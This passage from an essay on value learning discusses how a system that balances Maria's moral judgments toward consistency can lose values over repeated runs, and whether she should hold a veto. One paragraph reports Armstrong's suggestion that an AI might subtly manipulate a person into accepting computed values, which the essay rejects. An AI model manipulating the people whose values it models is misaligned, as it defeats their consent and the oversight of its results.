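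Errors make this more likely, because a process that reaches a stable state by mistake will stay there. Armstrong's example is someone who wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom. Balancing the two is difficult. If the person ever drops one, everything becomes easier, and the lost value is unlikely to come back.

One commenter on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* replied that self-consistency is a necessary condition, which many proposed goals don't meet, and that nobody had proposed it as the goal itself. The commenter added that one can look for a fixed point by means other than repeated revision.

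The 2021 model supports this reply up to a point. It defines the optimum by a score, not by whether revision has stopped, and its measure of faithfulness always compares the current judgments with the initial ones. A judgment that Maria gives up in one step can therefore return in a later one. Comparing with the initial judgments matches one of the remedies Armstrong lists, staying close to the starting point.

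But the protection disappears if the system uses each result as the starting point for the next run. Suppose Maria's first run ends with the income principle, and the system saves the outcome as her new initial judgments. That state now has a perfect score, so no later run on the same pool can leave it. Her view that guests should contribute is lost, as Armstrong predicted. To prevent this, a value learner should keep Maria's original statements and start every run from them, replacing a statement only when she has changed her mind herself.

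Another commenter suggested that resolving a contradiction should never make a person's morality less complex. Armstrong replied that he had once proposed something similar. A third objected that consistency and simplicity are hard to separate, since someone who stops applying different moral rules to different races ends up with a morality that is both simpler and more consistent.

Maria's case shows why the suggestion is still attractive. She might reasonably reject both equilibria and keep all five judgments as separate principles. With this pool, that state is best only if account and faithfulness each have more than 15 times the weight of systematicity, which limits systematicity's weight to about 0.03. If she rejects both results, the most likely explanation is that the designer's weights do not reflect how much she cares about simplicity.

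This suggests the strongest reply to the hazard, which is that a rejection is more data. The system can use it to correct the weights, record a stronger judgment or add a missing value, as with privacy in the surveillance example. The reply works as long as the person's rejection really counts. Armstrong notes that people tend to reject values just because someone else has computed them. He suggests involving the person in the construction, but he also says that one might want the AI system to subtly manipulate the person into accepting the result if it is safe enough. That would defeat the purpose, because her agreement would no longer show whether the result was hers.

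Yudkowsky considers giving a veto to a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He worries that this would give the past a veto over the future. Many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including some of its moral improvements. Giving Maria a veto might likewise protect a prejudice she would later be glad to have lost.

This worry is weak in the case of the heating bill. Yudkowsky himself thinks that people who help a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He would let an AI system go further if it could extrapolate reliably, but a model with seven sentences is far from able to do that. Maria should be able to overrule it, preferably with more than a yes or no. If she only says no, her answer doesn't show whether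 she objects to the principle, the charge or the way the system reached them.
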